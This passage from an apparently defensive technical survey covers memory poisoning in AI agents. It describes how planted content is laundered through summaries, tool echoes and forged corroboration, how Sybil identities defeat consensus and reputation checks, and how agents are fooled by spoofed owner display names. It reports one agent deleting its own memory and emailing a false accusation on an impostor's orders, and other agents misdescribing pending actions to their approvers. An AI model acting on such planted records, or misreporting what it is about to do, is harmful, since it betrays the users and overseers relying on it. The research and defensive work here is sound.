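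Ahad and colleagues call the consequence the Misattribution Gap, because people investigating such a failure are likely to blame the model. They ran three automated methods for diagnosing agent failures on 64 cases in which the planted document had caused the harm. One method attributed all 64 cases to a fault in the model, another attributed half of the cases to such a fault, and the third gave an ambiguous result every time. If a company then retrains its model, the violation will return because the document is still in memory.

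A label such as "company document" would not have solved this, because the planted policy was in the company's document store and the label would have been accurate. To judge the policy, the company would have to know who uploaded it and whether that person sets reporting policy.

### How consolidation loses or improves a label

A precise label is useful only as long as it stays with the content. Consolidation produces new text, which the software must label. It may label the summary "agent" because a model wrote it, or "user" because the session belonged to Bob. Either label gives the account number more authority than "external" did.

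Laundering means losing or improving a record's apparent origin through summarising, copying or repetition. Louck describes three ways in which an attacker can bring it about:

- In self-summarisation, the agent restates outside content in its own words. The account number from the email becomes the research agent's own note.
- In a trusted-tool echo, a trusted tool returns content that the attacker supplied. The research agent might pass the email through the company's translation tool, and the translated account number would then have the label "trusted tool".
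- In manufactured corroboration, the attacker plants several records that agree with one another. Three emails and a web page might all give the same false number.

An attacker needs no special effort to exploit self-summarisation. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain numbered workflow when setting up monitors, and a summariser stores it as the user's own workflow. They had six models summarise 96 attack cases from AgentDojo. Depending on the model, 95.8% to 100% of the summaries presented the outside content as user history, an established workflow or a confirmation.

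The attacks succeeded far less often, in 5.2% to 49.0% of these cases. A company that tested only for harmful actions could therefore conclude that its memory was secure when nearly every record from outside had been labeled with a more trusted source than it should have been. Those records stay in the store, where another task or model may act on them.

Once the summary exists, the origin is hard to recover. Xu and colleagues tried a filter that searched finished summaries for signs of an outside source, but attack success stayed at 86.7% with one summariser and 100% with another. When they had the summarisers mention the source in the text, the rates were 96.7% and 100%. In tests by So and colleagues, naming a password's owner in the sentence did change how agents behaved, but those agents could compare the name with the person they were serving. An agent told that an instruction came from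 a web page has no such comparison to make, and no rule required it to ignore the instruction.

Results from Dash and colleagues also suggest that a label only the model sees is weak protection. In part of their benchmark, emails, chat messages and web content arrived in a block marked as external data, and the agent had instructions to treat that data as untrusted. Across all their tests, including some without this marking, malicious content entered memory in 34% of cases with the agent OpenClaw and 67% with the agent HERMES. They attribute the difference to HERMES's design, which saves material more readily.

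The storage system can also drop the label. Ahad and colleagues tested Fides, a defence that labels data as trusted or untrusted while an agent works but keeps the labels for only one session. In 101 of 110 tests the label was gone when a later session retrieved the planted document, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Lin and colleagues point out that when a system distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may rank higher in retrieval and appear more authoritative than the entry did.

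### Louck's separation theorem

Louck argues that these failures are unavoidable for a whole class of defences. Suppose a defence D gives every record x one of three trust levels, in the order untrusted, agent, trusted. Let τ be any sequence of the three laundering steps, carried out without approval from a trusted party. The defence is malleable if, for some x and some τ,

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

In other words, the attacker can raise a record's trust level by transforming it. The security condition is that no record of untrusted origin may cause a consequential action unless enough independent trusted parties support it or the user freshly authorises that exact action. Louck derives three results:

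- A defence that decides from a record's text, or from a history that someone could derive from the text, is malleable and can violate the condition. The shortest route is to write untrusted content, paraphrase it and act on it.
- If nothing fixes the origin at the time of writing, the system can violate the condition.
- If trusted software fixes the origin at the time of writing, and only independent support or user authorisation can raise a record's authority, the condition always holds.

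The proof covers a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two supporting parties. A program checked all 3,270 states the model can reach and found no violation of the third result. Louck then extends that result to larger systems by showing that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The program checked this for the small model, and an argument by hand shows that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference.

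The third result follows largely from how the model is defined. In the model, paraphrasing can change a record's text and its recorded history but never its origin, and an action can occur only if the security condition already permits it. Louck notes that the condition holds after an action "by construction". The proof is a useful check that the rule has no loophole among the steps the model includes. It does not show whether a real memory system can keep the origin fixed while it merges, copies and rewrites records.

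The first result covers only lineage defences whose histories depend on the text, for example where a model reads two records and judges whether one derives from the other. In MAPLE-Guard, software instead logs each transfer as it happens, and paraphrasing a record does not erase that log. Louck accepts that a lineage system would withstand laundering if it bound each record's authority to its origin and carried that authority along unchanged, but regards such a system as a form of origin binding.

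All three results also assume that the attacker cannot forge an origin, break the cryptography or control the channel through which the user authorises actions, and that every write arrives through a channel whose identity the system has verified. Louck leaves memory shared between agents out of scope, so the theorem does not cover the purchasing assistant, which has two agents and 40 users.

### Five kinds of defence compared

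Louck tested the prediction on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in scenarios such as payments, purchases and changes to settings. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker's action took place. A direct attack uses the planted record unchanged. The laundering figure averages the results for the three channels.

| Defence | What it decides from | Direct attack | After laundering |
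|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | Whether the text looks harmless | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | Whether a record has a visible link to an untrusted one | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session flow control | Data tracked in the current session only | 84% | 68% |
| Origin binding | The source type fixed when the record was written | 0% | 0% |

Origin binding stopped all 192 attempts in each channel, so the true success rate of attempts in these scenarios is probably below 2%. Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources supported. When a legitimate action relied on an outside source alone, origin binding asked the user to confirm it.

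The rows for the weaker defences are more limited evidence than they seem, because Louck wrote simplified rules to represent each class of defence. The content rule approved an action if any supporting record looked harmless or if two records agreed, so it stopped laundered records no better than having no defence. Flow control treated everything in memory as clean, so its figures are identical to those without a defence. Such figures mostly reflect how often the models attempted the attacker's action, and they are not test results for the products on which Louck based the rules.

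Further tests with three models address part of this objection. In one test, the model scored each record from 0 to 100 for malice, and Louck tried a range of cutoffs. Tuning the cutoff helped, but no setting fully separated attacks from legitimate actions. A cutoff that allowed every legitimate action also let 25.9% of laundered attacks succeed. A stricter one reduced the attack success rate to 3.7% but allowed only a third of legitimate actions, and the strictest blocked everything.

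Louck also tested a stricter lineage rule. The original rule allowed an action whenever a record's history was unclear, and 78% of self-summarisation attacks succeeded. None succeeded when the rule refused those actions instead, but this also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear. The stricter rule still let through 74% of trusted-tool echoes, because those records had a real link to a trusted tool. Origin binding avoids the echo problem by checking what went into the tool. If the research agent passes an untrusted email to the translation tool, the translation is untrusted too.

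Louck also tested origin binding on Mem0, a commercial memory product that rewrites records as it stores them. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without origin binding and in none with it. The labels survived because separate software stored them outside the text that Mem0 rewrote.

### Forged labels

Storing labels separately from the text protects them only against attackers who cannot write to where the labels are stored. Xu and colleagues tested their own defence by corrupting its labels. Their system allows risky actions, such as payments, outgoing messages and password changes, only with a recorded confirmation from the user. Forging 10% of the confirmations gave an attack success rate of 8.8%, and marking 10% of the risky actions as harmless reading gave 11.2%. Relabelling 10% of outside sources as user history had no effect, because user history alone cannot authorise a risky action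 in this system.

Attack success rose almost in step with the share of forged labels, which suggests that most of the forgeries worked. A real attacker would need only one false entry stating that Alice confirmed the new account, not forgeries spread across a test set, so 8.8% does not estimate that attacker's chance of success. If only explicit confirmations can authorise payments, fewer labels are worth forging, but each one is more useful to an attacker.

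Several parties might be able to write such an entry, including an administrator, a compromised agent and a script running under an employee's account. If the memory files in the MemoryTrap attack had contained source labels, the script could have rewritten the labels along with everything else.

To make labels hard to forge, Louck proposes that trusted tools use mutually authenticated connections, present access tokens that work for only one service, or sign their responses. The label "trusted tool" then depends on a check of one particular tool's identity. If a system verifies that it is connected to the bank confirmation service but stores only "trusted tool", it doesn't keep the more useful fact of which tool answered. It can't later distinguish the bank's answer from the translation tool's, or find the bank's answers if the company learns that someone had broken into the service. If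 an intruder controls the real service, its false answers will still be correctly labeled "trusted tool".

### Where labels help

Checking labels takes very little time or computation. Neither MAPLE-Guard nor Louck's rule needs an extra call to a language model. Louck's check takes 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds for a model to judge a record's text. The check by Xu and colleagues added about 0.15 milliseconds in a small trial.

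A label can stop attacks that text filters miss when trusted software sets it from the channel. Xu and colleagues turned 3,680 web pages from a browser-security benchmark into memory tests. Two text filters let through 60.9% and 68.9% of the attacks. Their own system, which recorded everything from the browser as external, stopped all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate actions. The test made this perfect score easier to achieve, because every legitimate action had a recorded confirmation and none of the attacks did. Louck's results also support the use of labels. When Louck removed only the origin label from the defence, undisguised attacks succeeded 44% of the time, as often as with no defence.

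Even a very simple label can help. Ahad and colleagues changed their reporting pipeline to mark every uploaded document as external when storing it and, on retrieval, to remove instructions about which data fields to include from any marked document. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. The label was only partly responsible, because the removal step searched for certain patterns of wording, and Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rephrase the instructions to avoid them. They also warn that a summary can carry an external document's content into a record labeled internal. At the purchasing company, the same defense would also remove the instructions from a genuine reporting policy that Alice uploaded.

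For many outside authors, a system can record only a source type. The company may never learn who sent the email about the supplier's new account. If the mail software labels everything from the inbox as external, and every summary that contains the account number keeps that label, one rule is enough to stop the payments agent from using the number. If the supplier really has changed banks, the same rule delays the payment until someone at the company confirms the new account.

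## What corroboration proves and how it can be faked

Before paying into the supplier's new account, the company can check whether other records agree with the email. Corroboration means treating a record as more reliable because other records or parties agree with it. This agreement can be strong evidence, but only if the agreeing parties are separate.

### Why agreement is evidence

Suppose the company starts by giving the new account number a 10% chance of being genuine, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then receives a report that the number is correct, of a kind four times as likely to arrive if the number is genuine as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds by 4. For n independent reports,

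final odds = (1/9) × 4ⁿ

Three independent reports give odds of 64 to 9, or a probability of about 88%. Reports are independent if, given the truth about the number, the arrival of one doesn't change how likely the others are. If one party wrote all three, the second and third add no evidence, and the odds are 4 to 9, or about 31%.

Usually the company doesn't know which case it is in, and even a small chance of a common author matters. Say that each report arrives with probability 0.8 if the number is genuine and 0.2 if it is false, and that there is a 10% chance that one party wrote all three. The likelihood of seeing three reports is then

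- 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.541 if the number is genuine
- 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.027 if it is false

The ratio is about 20 instead of 64, so the company should be about 69% confident, not 88%. Even 69% is generous, because it assumes a single author would be as honest as any other source. A thief would send all three reports whenever the number was false, so together they are weaker evidence than one honest report.

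Two honest people who mistype a long account number will rarely make the same mistake. So if several records contain the same digits, either the number is right or the records have a common source, and the text of the records doesn't show which.

### One party posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to outvote or vouch for others. John Douceur analysed the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on peer-to-peer networks, where computers with no common owner store data for one another. He asked whether a computer in such a network could verify on its own that two identities belonged to different parties.

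A system could make each identity prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a puzzle that takes computing time. But a party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members, and if the tests happen at different times, one machine can pass them for any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't help, because once an attacker has enough false identities, those identities can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

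The purchasing company has such an authority for its own staff, because it issues one account to each employee. Louck relies on the same exception, using trusted software that identifies the party behind each channel. No such authority covers outside sources, and anyone can open ten email addresses. If a defence counts records instead of authors, an attacker can fake corroboration from a single address.

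### Consensus among records

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known consensus check for agent memory. The defence retrieves several records for a request, four by default, and has a model explain separately what each record implies for the task. It reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations, scores how much each chain differs from the others, and discards records whose score exceeds a threshold. It also stores the rejected chains as "lessons" and compares later plans with them.

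Comparing records can catch one that looks harmless by itself. The paper's example is a note to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems reasonable until a phishing email arrives. The other records would lead the agent to ignore that email, so the note stands out.

When an attacker had poisoned a hospital agent directly, the defence reduced attack success at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less. The agent still did what the attacker wanted in 6% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and search method, compared with 100% without the defence. The check was stronger when the agent retrieved more records. In one configuration, retrieving eight records instead of two cut the attacker's final success rate from 42% to 4%.

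Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory comes from normal use and only a small fraction is malicious. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that breaks this assumption. The attacker can write to memory and wants a hospital agent to import patient data without validating it. The attacker first plants three notes, worded like the agent's own, which state that an earlier system has already validated the data. Over ten more rounds, the attacker adds notes that cite a growing number of "prior runs" as precedent. The forged notes then make up the consensus, so an honest record would be the outlier.

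The attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, both without a defence and with either of two versions of A-MemGuard. It was less effective on agents that saw other evidence when deciding. A question-answering agent that also saw search results failed in 52% of trials without the defence and 46% with it. For a shopping agent that saw product listings, the figures were 48% and 38%. With only 50 trials per condition, both differences could be due to chance.

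The hospital result may overstate the danger to a well-filled memory. The comparison runs started with an empty store, and if the attacked runs contained only forged notes, the forgeries didn't have to outnumber genuine notes. The attacker could also mark the notes as the agent's own verified work. A system that authenticated each writer could have rejected that mark, or at least detected that all the notes had one author.

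Karamchandani and colleagues built their own filter, which looks for typical features of forged notes, such as a claim of more prior runs than the store contains. It reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on the hospital and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent. But it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew which patterns it looked for and rephrased the notes.

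They also describe A-MemGuard as effective against attacks that plant only a few records. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from its own version of the defence on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which one malicious email enters memory and later causes the agent to send private information to the attacker. With a memory that retrieves text fragments by similarity, the defence changed attack success from 80% to 70% for Kimi K2.5, from 20% to 25% for GPT-5.4 and from 10% to 15% for GLM-5. Each configuration had about 20 cases, so a five-point difference is a single case, but none of the three models benefited much.

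A likely reason is that consensus requires several records relevant to the same question, and an ordinary history may contain only one. *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark of memory poisoning, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the consensus check when there is only one record. At the purchasing company, the email about a new supplier's account may be the only record about that supplier.

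### Reputation scores

A system can also weigh each writer by past behaviour. In Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, each agent has a trust score based on a Beta-Binomial model, a standard method for estimating a rate from a growing count of good and bad outcomes:

trust = α / (α + β)

Evidence of good behaviour, such as consistent writes, raises α. Evidence of bad behaviour, such as contradictory writes, flagged content or a sudden burst of activity, raises β. In the tests, a new agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, so its trust is 0.67. An agent whose trust falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete records.

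Bhardwaj simulated ten agents with 200 operations each. When one of them planted false records, its trust fell to 0.05, while the honest agents averaged 0.95. A "sleeper" agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began planting contradictory content. Its trust ended at 0.25, low enough for the system to block it, and no honest agent lost access.

These tests didn't include attackers who work together or who return under new names. A new identity starts with a score of 0.67, well above the cutoff, so a blocked attacker who can register again regains the right to write. The same starting score could let an attacker with ten identities plant one record through each, and the system might not collect enough evidence against any one of them to block it.

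Another formula in the same paper also changes the score slowly. An agent starts at 1.0, and each contradictory write subtracts at most 0.02, and less as the agent's history grows. An agent could therefore make about 40 contradictory writes before the system blocked it, even if the system detected every one.

Whether a write counts as "contradictory" depends on what memory already contains. If several of the attacker's identities record the false account number first, Alice's correction contradicts the store, and her agent could lose trust for making it. Bhardwaj also notes that trust doesn't yet affect the ranking of search results. A record from an agent just above the cutoff is therefore as likely to reach the payments agent as one from an agent with a long honest history.

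### Signs of coordination

Agreement alone is a poor warning sign, because true records agree too, and MAPLE-Guard gives it very little weight. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look at how the agreeing records were written. When the agent retrieves a batch of records, their software checks the metadata to see whether the records share the same writers, were written in a short burst, and come from the same context. It flags batches that look coordinated, passes clean ones, and sends borderline ones to a language model that judges the text.

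They tested the defence against 12 attacks, across 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset. Its median recall, the share of poisoned batches or records it caught, rose from 0.30 to 1.00, with 68% fewer calls to the judging model. Most of the detection came from the metadata, which alone achieved a recall of at least 0.93 on two models for which the judge was unreliable. The judge's recall was 0.31 with Llama 3.1 70B and zero with a smaller Mistral model. The method also has a statistical guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays below about 8.2% on average.

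The metadata work because the tested attackers coordinated their writes. An attacker who knew the three signals could use a different account for each record, spread the records over weeks, and place them in unrelated conversations. Honest people can also produce these signals. If three employees leave a meeting with the supplier and each records the new account within the hour, their records arrive in a burst and share a context.

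Counting the writers who support a claim also requires each record to name its true writer. If an attacker can write under other agents' names, ten records from the attacker can appear to come from ten writers. A system can prevent this by verifying its writers, but it must also detect when two verified accounts belong to the same person.

### What makes two sources independent

Under origin binding, Louck accepts support for an outside value only from trusted parties, called vouchers, and requires two by default. Repeated outside records don't count, and neither does text inside a record that claims "Bank-confirmed". Louck doesn't try to infer independence from records.

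Two vouchers are independent under this rule only if they meet three conditions:

- They have different cryptographic identities, so one party can't sign as both.
- Different organisations or departments administer them, so one break-in or one dishonest administrator doesn't control both.
- They don't draw on the same upstream data.

The company's supplier registry and the bank confirmation service could qualify. Two services from the same vendor would not, even with separate keys.

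Louck tested the rule with three models by letting an attacker take over trusted vouchers and make them support the attacker's value. One version of the software counted vouchers. The other recorded each voucher's domain, meaning the organisation or data source behind it, and counted vouchers from the same domain as one.

| Vouchers the attacker controls | Vouchers required | Attack success, simple count | Attack success, shared domains merged |
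|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two that share an upstream source | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The simple count gave the same result whether or not the two vouchers were independent. Merging shared domains stopped the attack in which a single break-in produced both votes. Only a higher threshold stopped an attacker who had taken over two separate parties. The rate in the successful cases was 67% rather than 100%, probably because the models didn't attempt the attacker's action in every run.

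Louck recommends two vouchers for routine actions the company can reverse, more for large payments, permission changes and bulk data transfers, and fresh approval from the user for the most serious actions.

The software can merge only the domains it knows about. Suppose a clerk updates the supplier registry by copying the new number from the same email that the research agent read. The registry and the agent's note have different keys and administrators, but both got the number from one email. The registry's signature would not reveal this. To find such links, the company would have to record where each trusted source gets its data. Louck names an undetected common dependency as the main remaining risk.

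### Endorsement by a community

Requiring two vouchers with known owners suits a company, but a large community of users has no short list of trusted institutions. For such communities, Jiang and colleagues designed a system in which users build a shared store by approving entries one by one. It extends a single-user design that keeps outside content from reaching a sensitive tool until the user confirms the exact value.

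In the shared version, each confirmation is also a signed endorsement of that exact content for that exact tool. An identity can endorse an entry only once. Once an entry has N endorsements and a waiting period has ended, the system promotes it to "community-confirmed", and later users can use it without confirming it themselves.

A rejection freezes an entry's promotion and starts a review. It doesn't delete the entry immediately, because an attacker could then remove good entries by rejecting them. The reviewers are the next k eligible users who need the entry and haven't judged it before. If at least m accept it, the entry can continue towards promotion, and if enough reject it, the system removes it.

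A false entry can therefore pass in two ways. Either nobody rejects it before it has N endorsements, or somebody does and the panel wrongly accepts it. Let f be the number of identities the attacker ever controls, and fₛ the number of those that can sit on panels. Let q be the probability that an honest reviewer recognises the false entry, taken here to be the same before promotion and on the panel. Jiang and colleagues prove that for each attempt,

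P(promotion) ≤ (1 − q)^(N − f) + P(at least m − fₛ of the k − fₛ honest panelists accept)

The first term comes from counting endorsements. The attacker can supply at most f of the N endorsements, so at least N − f honest people must approve the entry. A single rejection would send it to the panel, so all of them must miss the problem. Showing the entry to more people doesn't help the attacker on this route, because each additional reader might reject it.

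With N = 14, the first term takes these values:

| Identities the attacker controls (f) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.0002 | Below 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If reviewers catch half of all false entries, an attacker with two identities has almost no chance of succeeding by this route. With ten identities, the chance is 256 times as high. With 14, the attacker needs no honest endorsements, so the reviewers' skill no longer matters.

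The panel term sets a floor on the bound that a larger N can't lower. In the main simulation, N was 10, the attacker had two identities, one of them eligible for panels, and honest reviewers caught 60% of false entries. At least 20 of a panel's 31 members had to accept an entry. The bound was 0.9% per attempt, and the panel term accounted for about 0.83 percentage points of it. Across five billion simulated attempts and nine attack strategies, the measured promotion rate stayed below the bound. These simulations used reviewers with preset error rates, so they test the protocol but not whether people or models can achieve those rates.

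The bound also applies to each attempt separately, so an attacker who submitted 100 different false entries, each with a 0.9% chance of promotion, could get about one promoted. The protocol limits how many entries each identity may submit, but an attacker with more identities can submit more.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

The value of q must hold for each honest reviewer even after all the earlier ones have missed the problem. Suppose 12 honest users rely on the same language model to check entries, and the model misses a certain false entry with probability 0.5. If the 12 checks were independent, all of them would miss the entry about once in 4,000 times, but if the model gives every user the same answer, they all miss it half the time.

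In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, correlated errors among reviewers increased the risk of both promoting false entries and removing good ones. They recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users. The protocol helps by sorting identities into pools, for example by organisation, and limiting how many endorsements count from each pool. But they point out that an attacker can choose whom to show an entry to, so q has to describe the weakest reviewers the attacker can reach, not the average reviewer.

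In their live test, communities of up to 90 agents built a knowledge base for telecom support. The test didn't follow the advice about different models, because in each run agents from a single model family both wrote and reviewed the entries. None of 12 planted attacks reached community-confirmed status, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as about 22%. The attacks were also direct injections, text written to take control of an agent, which a reviewer may recognise more easily than a plausible false fact.

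Reviewers can't detect some false facts just by reading them. An employee who sees a supplier's new account number can't tell from the digits whether it is genuine. If nobody checks with the bank, q is close to zero, the first term is close to 1, and 14 honest approvals add almost no evidence beyond the email itself. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for content that is simply false or misleading.

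### Where the cap on identities comes from

The guarantee requires f to be well below N, so it depends on how the system limits the attacker's identities. Jiang and colleagues leave this to an attestation layer, a service outside the protocol that issues identities based on cryptographic and organisational facts. No language model influences its decisions. Jiang and colleagues count f over the whole life of the system, because endorsements stay in the log. An account that an attacker controlled for one day therefore counts toward f permanently, and an attacker can't exceed the cap by behaving well for a year first.

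This is an assumption about the attestation layer, and neither the proof nor the simulations show that a real one would keep f at 2. Jiang and colleagues cite Douceur's result as the reason their guarantees for growing communities hold only where identities are attested or costly. Those guarantees also set N equal to f plus a safety margin, so an operator has to estimate f before choosing N. An operator who assumes two hostile identities when there are ten will set N too low, and the endorsements will not reveal the mistake.

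One way to limit f is to require a payment or some computing work for each identity. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992) proposed an early version, in which a sender's computer must do some work for every email. But as Douceur pointed out, an attacker may have far more resources than an ordinary member. If an account costs $5 to create, an attacker can create 14 for $70, a small sum for the chance to divert a large invoice. A price high enough to deter that attacker could also keep out honest users.

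Recent designs for agent memory rely more on making identities scarce and limiting what each can do. In Jiang and colleagues' protocol, an identity can endorse each entry only once, permanently. It needs a minimum standing to sit on a panel, and loses standing if a panel removes an entry it published. The proofs assume that the attacker is willing to use up every identity, so they don't depend on these penalties. Under Louck's rule, an attacker who wants a second vote has to break into a second organisation, because opening another account with the first doesn't provide one.

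Inside a company, agents are much easier to create than people's accounts. Bob can start ten agents in a minute, and each may have its own valid key. If the memory counts them as ten endorsers, Bob can outvote everyone in finance. The memory should count them as one endorser, which requires a verified link from each agent to the person it works for.

### What corroboration is still good for

Defenders of corroboration can reply that most wrong records don't come from an attacker with a dozen identities. Many are honest mistakes, and separate people or systems seldom make the same one. If the assistant files an escrow account as a supplier's usual account, the registry's and the bank's records will both contradict it, which is a reason to stop the payment. When Wei and colleagues tested misinformation in a team of agents, their consensus check raised task success from 80% to 95%.

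Corroboration also protects against an attacker who controls only one trusted source. In Louck's test, attackers who had compromised one source never succeeded when the rule required two to vouch. Without that rule, a thief could redirect payments by breaking into the supplier registry alone.

Corroboration also lets an agent use outside information that a strict label would block. When Louck removed the corroboration step from the defence, attacks still failed every time, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

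How often vouchers can do this depends on how many independent sources a company has, which Louck didn't measure in real use. The supplier's account number is a difficult case because, if the supplier really has changed banks, the registry still contains the old number and the bank confirmation service may be the only trusted source that supports the new one. If two vouchers are required, the assistant then has to ask someone with authority over payment details, and it needs a reliable way to verify that the person who answers is Alice.

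## Verifying users and the agents that act for them

When the assistant asks Alice to confirm the supplier's new account, the wording of the reply can't show that she wrote it. Bob, or a thief using his account, can type "This is Alice, go ahead" as easily as she can. Evidence of who replied has to come from how the person logged in and reach the stored record without passing through the model.

### From login to record

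The procedure for a user has four steps:

1. Alice logs in through the company's login service, which checks her password and a second factor, such as a code from her phone. The service issues a signed token containing her account identifier, a string that it never reassigns to anyone else.
2. The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, verifies the token's signature and expiry time and confirms that the service issued it for this application. It then keeps the identifier in its own session data.
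3. The application attaches the identifier to each message Alice sends, in a field separate from the text.
4. When it is time to store something, the application passes the identifier to the memory writer, the code that creates records. The model supplies the text but has no way to fill in the author.

The model must not decide who wrote a record, because a sentence such as "Alice has approved this" in an email could mislead it. An email address is a poor identifier because a company may give a former employee's address to a new employee, who would then appear to have written the old records.

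Consolidation often runs as a background job after everyone has logged out, so the application must pass the job each message with its sender's identifier. Otherwise, the summary will appear to come from the job itself. If the model merges a remark by Alice with one by Bob, the record has two authors, and naming only one would give that person's authority to the other's words.

Some agents keep information about their owner in text that the model can edit, such as the profile file in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes an attack that plants a web address in that file as the owner's backup location. When the owner later asks for some settings to be synced to the backup, the agent uploads passwords and keys to the attacker. It recognises that the upload is sensitive but treats the destination as approved by the owner. The entry can't be checked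 against an outside log, because the owner chooses the backup location. The application should therefore keep both the owner's identifier and any list of approved destinations where the model can't write.

### A false name in a chat

Chat services usually give each account a fixed identifier and let the user choose a display name and change it at any time. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when an agent relied on the display name. For two weeks, twenty researchers tested agents that ran on OpenClaw and had email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris.

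Another researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and asked Ash for things only the owner should get. In the channel they were already using, Ash noticed that the user ID was not the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no earlier messages there to compare with, and accepted the name and tone as proof of identity. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people. The impostor also changed the agent's name and reassigned administrative access. In a later test, a researcher used the same trick to report an invented emergency, and Ash emailed a false accusation against a named person to its whole mailing list.

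The study was exploratory, so it shows that this failure can occur but not how often. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's fixed user ID in the agent's instructions. The agent could then compare a sender's ID with the owner's in every channel, but the model would still make the comparison, and the impostor had been able to rewrite Ash's instruction files. Code outside the model can compare the two IDs more reliably.

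Programmers can also choose the wrong field to identify a user. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 security reports about OpenClaw from January to April 2026. Thirteen described the same mistake in the code for different chat services. The code checked the sender's name, which can change, against the list of people allowed to use the agent. On Nextcloud Talk, if the list contained "alice", any user could get in by changing their display name to "alice". On Telegram, a user can give up a username and someone else can claim it, along with any access the agent's owner had granted to that name.

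OpenClaw's automated tests didn't catch the Telegram flaw because one of them was written to pass when access by username worked. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the comparison with names and writing a tool that replaced the usernames in existing lists with numeric IDs, which required no new cryptography.

In ten more reports, OpenClaw accepted messages without verifying that they came from the chat service. Without that check, even a fixed identifier doesn't show who sent a message, because anyone who can send the application a forged message can put Alice's ID in it. Many chat services sign the messages they deliver, and the application has to check the signature before it reads the sender's ID.

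In a group chat, the application also has to record the sender of each message, not just the person who started the conversation.

### Shared accounts and guests

If six warehouse workers use one tablet with one login, the company can verify the account but not the person. It can accurately attribute their records only to "warehouse tablet", and it can limit that account's rights. To know which worker made a statement, the company needs each one to identify themselves first, for example with a badge or a PIN. A personal account has the same weakness when its owner leaves a device unlocked. Bob could use Alice's laptop to create records under her identifier until the session expires.

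Guests have no account. When a supplier's sales representative joins a chat with the assistant, the application can create a random identifier for the visit and keep the guest's statements out of later conversations. An employee who wants to save one of those statements can store it under their own name, with a note that the guest supplied it.

A public service may have thousands of guests, and one person could pose as many of them. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a way to limit this without learning who anyone is. A person shows a government identity credential from an EU digital wallet to one issuer, which returns a limited number of anonymous tokens. The person's browser spends a token at each site. The site learns only that a trusted issuer has checked a real person. During one period, a person can appear on any one site as at most k visitors.

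Porcelli's tokens could limit how many false identities a guest uses to support a claim in a shared memory. That limit depends on wallets allowing each person only one pseudonym at the issuer, which current wallets don't enforce. Porcelli designed the tokens to keep a guest's visits unlinked, so the memory couldn't build up a guest's reputation or find everything a dishonest guest had written on earlier visits. A token also doesn't show that a human wrote the text, because people may let software use their tokens.

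### Fresh proof for sensitive writes

Alice's login from this morning is enough for saving her preferred report format. Before a change to a supplier's account number, the company can require her to prove her identity again, a practice called step-up authentication.

A confirmation in the same chat doesn't provide this proof. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites two more cases from the study by Shapira and colleagues. In one, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested it, who wasn't the owner. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an email claiming to be from their owner, but then tried to verify it by asking the owner's Discord account, which the attacker could also have controlled.

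The request should therefore reach Alice by a route that the conversation can't change. The application can look up her identifier in the employee directory and send a prompt to the login app on her phone. The prompt should show the account number exactly as the application will store it, with no description written by the model. *Approve What, Exactly?* cites reports of agents that misdescribed a pending action to the person approving it, and of released products that carried out a different action from the one the user had approved.

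This would stop a thief who has only Alice's password or her open session, but not one who also has her unlocked phone.

### What counts as one agent

Agents also need verified identities because they write most of the records. According to Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, agents today typically identify themselves with strings they declare themselves. An agent puts "payments agent" in a field and other software takes it as true. Before a company can replace this with something verifiable, it has to decide what the name refers to. There are four candidates:

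- The model is the neural network that generates the text. Many companies use the same model, so its name can't carry one company's permissions. It can help to find records written by a faulty version.
- The program is the code, instructions and tools that make up, say, the research agent. Permissions fit well here, because the company knows what this program is for.
- The running instance is one copy of the program, perhaps started at 9:02 to handle Bob's request. If a malicious email misleads this copy, the company will want to find its records and keep those of other copies.
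- The operator is the person or organisation that answers for what the agent does.

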